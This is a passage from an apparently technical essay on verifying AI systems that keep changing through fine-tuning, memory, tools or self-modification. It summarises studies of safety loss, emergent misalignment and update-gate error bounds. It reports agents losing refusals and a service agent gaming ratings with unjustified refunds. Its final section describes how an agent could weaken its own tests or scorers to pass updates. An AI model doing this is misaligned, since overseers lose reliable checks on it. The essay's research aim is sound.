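*An Incremental Verification Framework for Component-Based Software Systems* (Johnson, Calinescu and Kikuchi, 2013) applies a probabilistic form of this rule to systems whose parts are added and removed over time. Its example is an online service on four servers, two running the web and application software and two running copies of the database. Each copy has a 95 percent chance of surviving the period under study, and the service needs only one, so the database survives with probability 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975. The web and application software is far more reliable, so the probability for the whole service is also about 0.9975.

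In one scenario, a web server fails. Johnson and colleagues' tool recalculates the reliability of the web and application part, which falls to 0.9949, and then of the whole service, which falls to 0.9924. It doesn't recheck the database or the other servers. An administrator then adds a third copy of the database. The tool checks the new server and the new copy, and the database part's reliability rises to about 0.9999. The tool doesn't recalculate the whole service, because in this model a more reliable part cannot make the service less reliable, so 0.9924 is still a safe lower estimate. When a database server lost some of its disk capacity, the tool's recheck took less than half a second at every system size they tried, while the time for a full recheck grew rapidly with size.

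These savings depend on what the interfaces include. Suppose the sensor's new radio delivers 97 percent of messages but sends them in bursts that overfill the relay's memory. The relay then discards messages even though A still holds, because A doesn't limit how fast they may arrive. Engineers can keep their old evidence only if the interface covers every way one component can affect another.

### Choosing when to switch

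Evidence about the old and new versions does not cover the switch between them. If an engineer replaces a payment component halfway through a payment, the customer may pay twice or not at all, even if both versions work perfectly.

*The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) gives the classic solution, which separates rules about changing a system's structure from its components' work. Kramer's lecture slides, *Dynamic and Adaptive Systems* (2012), set out the rules. A passive component answers requests from others but starts nothing itself. A quiescent component is passive and has no transaction in progress or about to begin. Engineers may create a component at any time, but may connect or disconnect it only when it is quiescent, and delete it only when it is quiescent and has no connections.

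Kramer's example is a database whose nodes form a ring. Any node can change a value, and the change then travels round the ring. Two properties make it safe to alter the ring: the nodes hold the same value whenever they are all passive, and the system always eventually reaches a state in which they are all passive. Without the second property, a change to the ring could wait forever.

Some requirements also have to hold during the switch. Kramer lists checking them as a research problem and cites 2006 work by Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng. Their approach uses temporal logic to state what the old program must satisfy until the switch, what the new one must satisfy afterwards, and what must remain true throughout. For a messaging program that changes its encryption, the requirements that must remain true throughout might include that no message is sent unencrypted and that the receiver can decode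 every message already on its way.

This part of the method works well for AI models, because nobody has to predict what the new weights will do. A company can let existing conversations finish on the old version and send new ones to the new version. Agents that do long tasks are harder to update this way, because they can have a transaction in progress even when they are using no computing power. For example, an agent may have offered a customer a refund and be waiting three days for a reply. Developers can let the old version finish such tasks or give the new version a record of every outstanding promise.

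### Why a weight update has no boundary

Switching at a safe moment is of limited use if nobody knows which claims to recheck. Neural network components lack the kind of interfaces that Johnson and colleagues rely on, because the same weights contribute to answers on many unrelated subjects.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 1. For the input (1, 1), the model gives the right answer, 2. Its developers then train it on a new example, (1, 0), for which the right answer is 3. Ordinary training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero. The model now gets the new example right, but answers (1, 1) with 4.

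This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The model could have given both answers, 3 and 2, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training did not reach those weights because nothing in the new data represented the old task.

In a network of this size, an engineer can see that changing w₁ affects every input whose first number isn't zero, but no one can identify the affected inputs this way for a language model. The developer may know which old skills to protect, but recent experiments have found changes in behaviour that had no obvious connection with the training.

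### Harmless training that weakens safety

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of Meta's open model Llama 3. At first, neither carried out any of the harmful requests in the test. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, one version carried out 59.6 percent of the harmful requests and the other 85.7 percent. Two other learned abilities, including answering science questions, fell much less. A developer who checked only those abilities might have approved the update.

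The loss is not always so large. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. On dangerous medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses 1.6 percent of the time. A medical version of it called UltraMedical did so 61.2 percent of the time, but another medical version did so only 4.8 percent of the time. An engineer can therefore infer little about the damage from knowing only that a model was fine-tuned on medical data, because the damage also depends on how the developer trained it.

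Even the direction of the effect can be disputed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models they came from, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. The two papers used different tests, and refusing to help a robot harm a patient may not be the same skill as refusing a dangerous medical question.

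Models that generate their own training data can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model was less safe after this training. When they ran the method themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A separate agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Later safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training.

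### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested emergent misalignment in four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. It trained one version of each model on insecure code and another, with the same recipe, on secure code to control for the effect of training on code. It then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. In all four models, alignment scores fell after training on insecure code.

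*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on a truthfulness test and 13.4 on a general alignment test. Other kinds of narrow training can also increase misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

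The effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment when researchers trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code. In its own tests of models from four families, those that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), though the paper cautions that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

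For assurance, this unpredictability is a bigger problem than the average size of the effect. If training on insecure code always damaged honesty, engineers would know to recheck honesty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damage varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training partly predicted it. Such predictions could help engineers decide what to test first. But engineers would still have to think of the questions, and a partial prediction can't justify skipping a test in the way that Johnson and colleagues' tool skips a component.

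### Agents that change through memory

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of lessons from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks. At each step the agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons. Safety fell in all seven models, both on the web and in a simulated household.

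Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
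| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control is strong evidence that the content of the lessons caused the change. Zhao and colleagues argue that lessons from harmless tasks push the agents towards acting because they describe how to get things done and never when to stop. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe. Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem but also led the agents to refuse some harmless tasks.

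Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules lowered the attack success rate to 13.1 percent.

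They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. That one customer was enough to cause the collapse, whereas the self-trained models got worse gradually.

Measuring how memory affects an agent's safety takes care, because the agent's tasks may also become riskier over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, dating from when the energy company was approaching collapse. The agent's violations increased, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the agent's memory at different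 stages and asked the agent the same questions with each copy, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent with memory had retrieved.

Violations measured this way still rose as memory grew, both for office assistants with eight kinds of memory and for agents that keep notes in ordinary files, even though nobody was attacking these systems. In one case, an assistant processed two emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, and stored a summary giving the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. The rates come mainly from questions chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

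Notes are readable, unlike weights, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues could build a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent replies. It caught at least 97 percent of the violations in their tests. Its usefulness also depends on how many safe replies it stops, since a monitor that flagged every reply would catch every violation.

### Agents that change through tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues also gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then have to unpack another archive that could contain a file path crafted to reach outside the chosen folder. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. These figures do not separate the effect of reuse from the models' general tendency to write insecure code, but they illustrate a familiar failure of assume-guarantee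 reasoning. The first task worked because the archive was harmless, and nobody recorded that assumption before the agent reused the tool.

The workflow experiment had a clearer baseline. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved ordinary programming problems. The final design makes three separate attempts and picks the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, though the model had not changed and none of the steps looked dangerous. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could mean choosing working malicious code over a harmless imitation. Separate checks of the model and the selection step could easily have missed the problem, because the danger came from combining them.

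### Small modules, replay and constraints

One response to the evidence about weights is to leave the original model unchanged and train a small module beside it. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, W has 16.8 million numbers and the module has 262,144.

The module is small, but it is used to compute every answer. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful material did. The two Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also became misaligned when trained with rank-32 modules. Freezing the original weights keeps a copy that can be restored, but it does not preserve the model's behaviour once the module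 is added.

A switch that controls when a newly trained module is used could make an update's effects more local. Suppose a company trains a module to process invoices and uses it only for requests that arrive through the invoice system. The original model alone handles all other requests, so the existing evidence about that model still applies to them. The engineers then need new evidence only about invoices and the switch. However, nothing the module learns can help with any other work.

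Another response is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. This protects the behaviour those examples cover, but it may do so by changing other behaviour. In the two-weight model, training on (1, 0) and (1, 1) together leads to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which gets both right. But the answer to (0, 1), which was neither replayed nor newly trained on, changes from 1 to −1. Without replay it would have stayed at 1.

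Regularisation instead penalises movement away from the old weights. If the penalty on w₁ counts as much as the error on the new example, w₁ stops at 2. The model then answers 2 where it should answer 3, and 3 where it should answer 2. Better methods penalise only the changes that matter for a particular behaviour. *RefusalGuard* limits training to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals. With this limit, the models kept much more of their safety after the mathematics training and still did well at mathematics. *SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable safety module after fine-tuning. In its tests, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2 to 39.9 percent, and the module lowered it to 28.4 percent with almost no effect on accuracy at the new task.

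These gains are useful, and *SafeGene*'s models were safer on its tests than before fine-tuning. But the gains support only a claim about refusals, and don't show that the rest of the old evidence still holds. The certified regions of weights described earlier give a stronger guarantee, but only for requirements that engineers can calculate. Mixing in other data, a common remedy, can even hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this after training GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and other data. The bad behaviour came back when a question was in a format that resembled the training material, such as a code template.

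### Testing everything again

If engineers cannot tell which claims an update affects, the most direct solution is to recheck all of them. This may be practical for a model that changes a few times a year. However, it repeats the work that reusing old evidence was meant to avoid, and it is only as reliable as the tests.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether an update made a model safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was fine-tuned on school mathematics. The new version scored well below the original for harmfulness on SORRY-Bench, but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report that safety results can also vary surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.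 If two training runs that ought to be equivalent give different scores, engineers can't treat one good score as evidence about the training recipe, and have to test the exact weights they will release.

A sensible suite would therefore use several safety tests and include prompts that resemble the new training data, since ordinary questions may miss conditional misalignment. For an agent with memory, the engineers would also need to run the suite with the memory loaded, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and repeat it as the memory grows. The customer service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60, so with monthly tests it could give away refunds for weeks. More frequent tests shorten that period but give unsafe updates more chances to pass by luck.

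### Restoring a saved version

Restoring an old set of weights brings back exactly the network that engineers tested. None of the other responses can do this, so a saved version is useful even when nobody understands what went wrong. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are usually even easier to reverse than changes to the model.

Some self-modifying systems are designed to reverse their own changes. Ren and colleagues trace this to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undoes a system's past self-modifications unless they have led to lasting increases in the rate of reward. The algorithm doesn't have to predict what a change will do. But like the Gödel machine, it protects only reward, so if the customer service agent's reward were its ratings, the algorithm would keep the agent's habit of giving refunds.

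Restoring the weights also restores only part of the agent. In Ren and colleagues' notation, the engineers tested a pair (θ₁, Σ₁) of weights and scaffold. Suppose a faulty update changes the weights to θ₂, and over the next month changes to the agent's notes and tools turn the scaffold into Σ₂. If the engineers then restore only θ₁, they get (θ₁, Σ₂), which nobody has tested. The old model will read notes that the faulty one wrote, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that notes can change its behaviour even when each looks harmless. For the old evidence to apply again, the engineers also have to restore the notes and tools they tested with θ₁.

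Even after a company restores an earlier model, the effects of the faulty version may go beyond the emails and refunds it has already sent. Other agents may have copied its notes into their own memories, and a customer database may contain its mistakes. Its conversations may also be in the training data, in which case the next update could teach the restored model the same fault. A company can prepare by labelling every note, tool and training example with the version that produced it. Without those labels, it would have to either delete a month of useful records or keep whatever the faulty version left among them.

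## Approving updates one after another

If old evidence no longer applies after an update, a gate has to evaluate the update using new evidence. A gate that is reliable enough for one update may not be reliable enough for the thousands that a continually changing system can produce. This is true even when the updates come from an ordinary training process that doesn't depend on the gate, and the problem is worse when the updates do depend on it.

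### How small error rates add up

A gate's false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that it accepts an update that is in fact unsafe. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n unsafe updates is:

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent after 100 unsafe updates, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000.

Safe proposals don't add to this risk. A model with a five-hour cycle, like Composer's, would produce about 1,750 updates a year. If one in ten were unsafe, the gate would have a 16 percent chance each year of approving at least one unsafe update. If the gate's errors came in clusters, that chance would be lower, but the average number of errors would be the same, so a year with any errors would tend to have several.

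A fixed list of configurations limits this risk. The underwater vehicle described earlier had 147 configurations. Suppose engineers checked each one once, and each check had a 0.1 percent chance of passing a bad configuration. Even if all 147 were bad, the chance of passing at least one would be 14 percent. The vehicle could then switch between configurations a million times without raising that chance, as long as the conditions assumed in the checks still held. A learning system, however, adds a new configuration to check with every update.

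Developers can respond by making the gate stricter over time. For example, they could require a false acceptance rate of 0.01/n² for the nth update. These rates add up to about 1.6 percent, which limits the chance of ever accepting an unsafe update, however long the system runs. But by the 100th update the rate has to be one in a million, and a gate that strict will also reject many safe updates.

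### Accepting only what the system can prove

A gate that never made a mistake would avoid the problem altogether. The Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, is an attempt to design one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives its starting program two parts: a problem solver, which can be an ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the ways the environment may behave, and the utility that the machine should maximise. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

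utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that, if the axioms are consistent, an accepted change is globally optimal, meaning that waiting for another would be worse. The proof must also account for the change's effect on all later changes, since a rewrite may replace the searcher. A looser version accepts any rewrite the machine can prove will not make things worse, which is closer to what a safety gate needs.

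Such a machine does not accumulate errors the way a statistical gate does. Its thousandth change is as well founded as its first as long as the axioms are true, but any of the changes may be a mistake if an axiom is false.

Some of the required proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the machine will run for a long time, the time saved will clearly outweigh the time needed to make the change, so the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either choice. This proof relies mostly on facts about code, but proving that new weights will serve a chatbot's users better would require axioms about how people behave. Schmidhuber points out that designers can formalise uncertain knowledge, for instance as a set of possible probability distributions. But if the set is broad enough to be sure of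 including the real world, the machine may be able to prove very little from it. Narrowing the set makes proofs easier but also makes it more likely that the set excludes the real world.

The search can also take far too long. The initial searcher tries all possible proof-generating programs, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time. It needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best program would take alone, but the constant can be enormous. In a language with ten instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program could write the proof in one second, the search might take trillions of years. The machine may speed up its own search, but it must first prove that the faster search is useful.

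Finally, logic limits what any computer can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, but replies that humans can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. That reply is less convincing when people could support an improvement with good evidence but not a proof, as with nearly every update to a language model. A gate that demands proof would reject all such updates, so later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes instead.

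### Two conditions for a stream of updates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies what a gate that relies on tests can achieve. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at step n, and tₙ the true acceptance rate, the probability that the gate accepts an update that is in fact safe. Scrivens requires a gate to meet two conditions:

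1. δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
2. t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

Condition 1 leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe update. Condition 2 rules out a gate that rejects everything or becomes so strict that the system eventually stops changing.

The main results concern classifiers, gates that measure some features of an update and accept it if the measurements look safe enough. Scrivens assumes that the measurements of safe and unsafe updates overlap. The two acceptance rates then obey a bound:

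tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β depend on the overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate gives each update a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves of equal width. Scrivens calls the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, the separation. For a separation of 1, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 give a valid bound. If the gate may accept only one in 1,000 unsafe updates, it can accept at most 2.7 percent of the safe ones. (The exact maximum is 1.8 percent.)

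With the schedule of 0.01/n² and a separation of 1, the bounds on the true acceptance rates add up to about 0.45. Even if every update were safe, the gate would on average accept fewer than one, however long the stream. Scrivens proves that the sum stays finite for any schedule that falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, so a classifier with such a schedule cannot meet both conditions.

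Some schedules fall more slowly and still have a finite sum. For example, 1/(n(ln n)²) adds up to about 2.1 when it starts at n = 2, and developers could multiply it by a small constant to reduce the total risk. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier may meet both conditions with such a schedule, and with the two bell curves it does. The impossibility therefore applies to a large class of schedules, not to classifiers in general. Scrivens describes that class as the practically relevant one, but developers can choose a schedule outside it.

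### Eighty-seven updates in a million

No real system runs forever, so Scrivens also calculates how many safe updates a classifier can accept in N steps. The total risk budget B is the sum of the false acceptance rates, and the best plan is to spread it evenly:

maximum accepted = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + separation)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With a million steps and a budget of 1, the gate may accept one unsafe update in a million. One millionth of the curve lies below −4.753. Adding a separation of 1 gives −3.753, and the share below that point is 0.0000872. Multiplying that share by a million steps gives Scrivens's figure of about 87.

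A budget of 1 is lenient, because if all million updates were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would again be 63 percent. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling falls from 87 to 2. The figure of 87 assumes that all million updates are safe, and it includes harmless updates that improve nothing.

The result depends heavily on the separation:

| Separation | Maximum accepted out of a million safe updates (budget of 1) |
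|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | about 600,000 |

Scrivens reports measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems, which would put the ceiling below 87. But the separation depends on what the gate measures, and developers can sometimes improve it. If the overlap comes from random noise in a test, averaging 25 independent runs cuts the noise to a fifth and raises a separation from 1 to 5. Repetition doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the danger. For example, a model that misbehaves only when a question resembles its training data would pass 25 runs of ordinary questions as easily as one.

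Developers also need evidence that a gate meets its budget. Under the formula for closed-box testing, they could claim a false acceptance rate below one in a million only after the gate had correctly rejected about three million updates known to be unsafe. Scrivens shows that when a gate learns from labelled examples, the number it needs grows rapidly as its permitted error rate falls. In a simulation that supplied five new examples per step, the gate had too few at all 200 steps. For many systems, this shortage of known unsafe updates may matter more than the theoretical ceiling.

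### What a verifier certifies

Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 updates with about 500,000 for a verifier, which accepts an update only if it is proved safe. The larger figure assumes that the verifier accepts half of the safe updates. In Scrivens's demonstrations, the verifier accepted 29 percent of them for a small controller and 35 percent for a language model.

The verifier works by drawing a ball around a set of weights that someone has already shown to be safe. Imagine a robot whose path never comes within half a metre of an obstacle. If changing the weights by one unit can shift the path by at most 10 metres, any change smaller than 0.05 units leaves the robot clear of every obstacle. In general, the radius is:

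r = m / L

Here m is the safety margin, and L is the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. The gate only has to measure how far the new weights are from the old ones. This approach resembles the certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

Checking a distance against a limit is a yes-or-no classification. Scrivens's bound doesn't apply to it because the bound assumes that unsafe updates can occur wherever safe ones do, and the ball contains no unsafe updates. The advantage therefore comes from knowing that a whole region of weights is safe, and a classifier could use that knowledge too.

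The figure of 500,000 is also a poor measure of how far the system can improve, because the ball stays where it is. After half a million accepted updates, the weights are still within r of where they started. Scrivens calculates that the ball has room for about 3.5 training steps for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 2.3 for a model the size of Qwen-7B. Going further requires showing that a new starting point is safe, which the distance check cannot do.

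Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, by training a LoRA module of 147,456 numbers on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 16 is roughly what a model gets by guessing among 16 equally likely tokens at each point. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice the value after training. By this definition, all 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it.

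Fifty passes in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than 6 percent of such changes are unsafe. Any stronger claim depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from random changes to the weights and multiplied by five as a safety margin. Training does not change weights at random, so it could move them in a direction that the estimate missed, where perplexity rises much faster. Scrivens presents the guarantee as conditional on the estimate and reports unconditional guarantees only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

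The experiment also didn't test the formula very hard. The margin was 16.3 and L was 0.168, which gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the trained module's weights. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 1.5 times the capped radius away. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low, and without the cap the verifier would have approved unsafe weights.

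Even a perfect certificate of this kind would show only that the model still predicts text reasonably well, and such a model can still write instructions for a crime. A perplexity limit might well have approved the fine-tuning that made the Llama models described earlier less safe, since their other abilities declined much less than their safety did. To certify safe conduct, engineers would need a numerical measure of it and a proven limit on how quickly that measure can change with the weights.

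### Capacity and the ability to keep learning

Self-modification can also remove the guarantee that a system will learn reliably. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, whatever the data are like, a learner with enough examples will very probably choose a model almost as accurate as the best one available to it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that this guarantee holds under self-modification if and only if the capacity of the models the agent can reach stays bounded.

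Capacity here means the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, models that accept every number above some threshold have a capacity of 1, because they can label a single point either way but cannot accept the smaller of two points and reject the larger. Models that accept every number between two limits have a capacity of 2, because they cannot accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one.

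A family of models with a capacity of 150 can fit some sets of 150 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that the model has learned anything. More data solves the problem if the capacity is fixed, but if an agent can keep raising its capacity, no amount of data is enough for every model it might reach.

The capacity limit has to apply to the whole set of models the agent can reach. A single frozen model has zero capacity because it labels each point in only one way, but an agent that can replace it with any other frozen model can reach every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues therefore require all accepted models to belong to one family, chosen beforehand.

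A fixed list of models meets this condition. A list of 147 models, for example, has a capacity of at most 7, because labelling eight points in every possible way would take 256 models. Updating weights in a fixed architecture also meets it, because a computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits, so the list of possible versions is finite, though very long. Composer's updates would therefore meet the condition as long as Cursor did not keep enlarging the model. Only agents that keep adding weights, tools or stored knowledge can break the limit.

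Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will exceed the limit, but they assume that the agent's utility directly rewards higher capacity. Real agents may have no such reward but could still exceed the limit by making additions that each seem useful. The theorem doesn't show how often that would happen.

### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two parts. The capacity gate accepts a new model only if it belongs to the chosen family, whose capacity is at most K. The validation gate compares the new model with the old one on examples that neither has trained on:

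new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

The margin ε is the largest difference between measured and true error that any model in the family is likely to show on these examples, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Suppose ε is 1 percentage point, τ is half a point, and the old model has a measured error of 20 percent. The new model's measured error must then be 17.5 percent or less. The old model's true error is at least 19 percent and the new one's is at most 18.5 percent, so the update reduces true error by at least half a point.

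The margin ε holds for every model in the family at once, so if the validation examples are representative, all the decisions are sound. The developer can reuse the same examples for every update and, as with a fixed list, takes the risk that they are unrepresentative only once. The chance of a mistake therefore does not grow with the number of updates, unlike in the example at the start.

The rule also limits the number of accepted updates. If the starting error is 20 percent and the best model in the family has an error of 10 percent, the rule can accept at most 20 updates that each reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. It would therefore fail Scrivens's second condition on any fixed task. This is a reason to doubt that the condition should apply generally, because a system that has learned its task well has little need to accept changes forever.

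Wang and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems. In one, a classifier could raise the degree of its polynomial step by step up to 30, with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. Its final error on new data was 35.0 percent under the two-gate rule and 40.9 percent under another rule, which accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise the training error. Because the researchers had flipped 35 percent of the labels at random, 35 percent was about the lowest error any model could have achieved. But the other rule did not use the validation examples, so this comparison cannot show how much the capacity limit added to ordinary validation.

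The experiment also reveals how demanding the theorem is. The margin has the form:

ε = c × √((K + ln(1/a)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples, a is the accepted chance that they mislead the gate, and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With the experiment's values (K = 31, n = 60 and a = 0.05), the square root is 0.75. The researchers set c to 0.1, so an update had to cut the error by at least 15 points. With c set to 1, it would have had to cut the error by 150 points, which is impossible. A value of 0.1 is too low for a worst-case guarantee, since for some families with a capacity of 31, the largest difference on 60 examples averages about 28 points.

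A follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that a self-modifying system can seem competent while becoming harder to correct. Its toy experiment compared a learner that stopped training at a preset limit with one that continued. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first learner and 0.058 for the second. After the same small amount of corrective training, accuracy on new examples of the correction rose by 0.50 points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second. These differences are smaller than the reported variation in the results, and Wang and colleagues describe the study as an illustration. They also argue that a two-gate rule gives no protection if the agent can rewrite the gate.

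### Worst-case guarantees and large networks

For a large network, the theorem's margin is too wide to be useful. Wang and colleagues estimate that the capacity of a common type of network with W weights is proportional to W ln W. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a network with a billion weights has a capacity of about 20 billion. Reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 200 trillion validation examples.

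Large networks often predict new data well after training on far fewer examples than such theory requires. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees success on every possible kind of data, including data designed to mislead the learner. When capacity grows without limit, the guarantee fails for some kinds of data, but it may still hold for the data the system encounters.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks routinely do better than the theory predicts, but argue that an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk, and that whatever helps a single large network learn well cannot be relied on to protect such an agent. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments with small classifiers are weak evidence that it applies to large networks. Their claim that developers of high-stakes systems without capacity limits have "no basis for trust" goes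 too far, because tests on new data also provide a basis.

Those tests need no limit on capacity if the developer collects new examples for each update after training has finished. About 18,000 examples are enough to measure one model's error to within a percentage point with 95 percent confidence. To be equally confident that the measurements for 1,000 successive models are all that accurate, the developer would need about 53,000 new examples for each model. With a five-hour cycle, that is about three examples a second. Limiting capacity lets the developer reuse old examples, which is most valuable where labels are expensive and the model is small. A factory's fault detector with 30 inputs might be such a case.

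Capacity can also serve as a warning sign. Nobody can calculate an agent's true capacity, but Wang and colleagues suggest tracking rough substitutes, such as the number of documents the agent can search or the number of tools it has written. If its tool library doubles in a month while the amount of test data stays the same, the developer has a reason to pause updates.

Both the two-gate rule and repeated testing with new examples control only the kind of error that the developer chooses to count. If every wrong answer counts equally, a gate could approve an update that corrects 500 small mistakes in 10,000 answers and adds ten dangerous ones. The developer would need a separate limit for dangerous answers and far more tests to show that each update stays below it.

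## When the system can influence its own checks

The calculations about gates assume that an update cannot affect the gate that checks it. This assumption is easy to miss because engineers of self-adaptive software could usually take it for granted. Nothing in the sensor network, for example, can change the feedback loop's code or its limit on packet loss. The managing system and its verifier stay fixed while the managed system changes.

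An agent that rewrites its own code has this separation only if engineers build it in. The agent's tests may be in the same folder as its program, and it may have permission to edit both. It could then make the tests easier or change the program that scores them. If it can edit the procedure that proposes updates, it may start proposing whatever updates will pass, whether or not they are useful. Even an agent that can edit none of these may learn to predict which updates the gate will accept.

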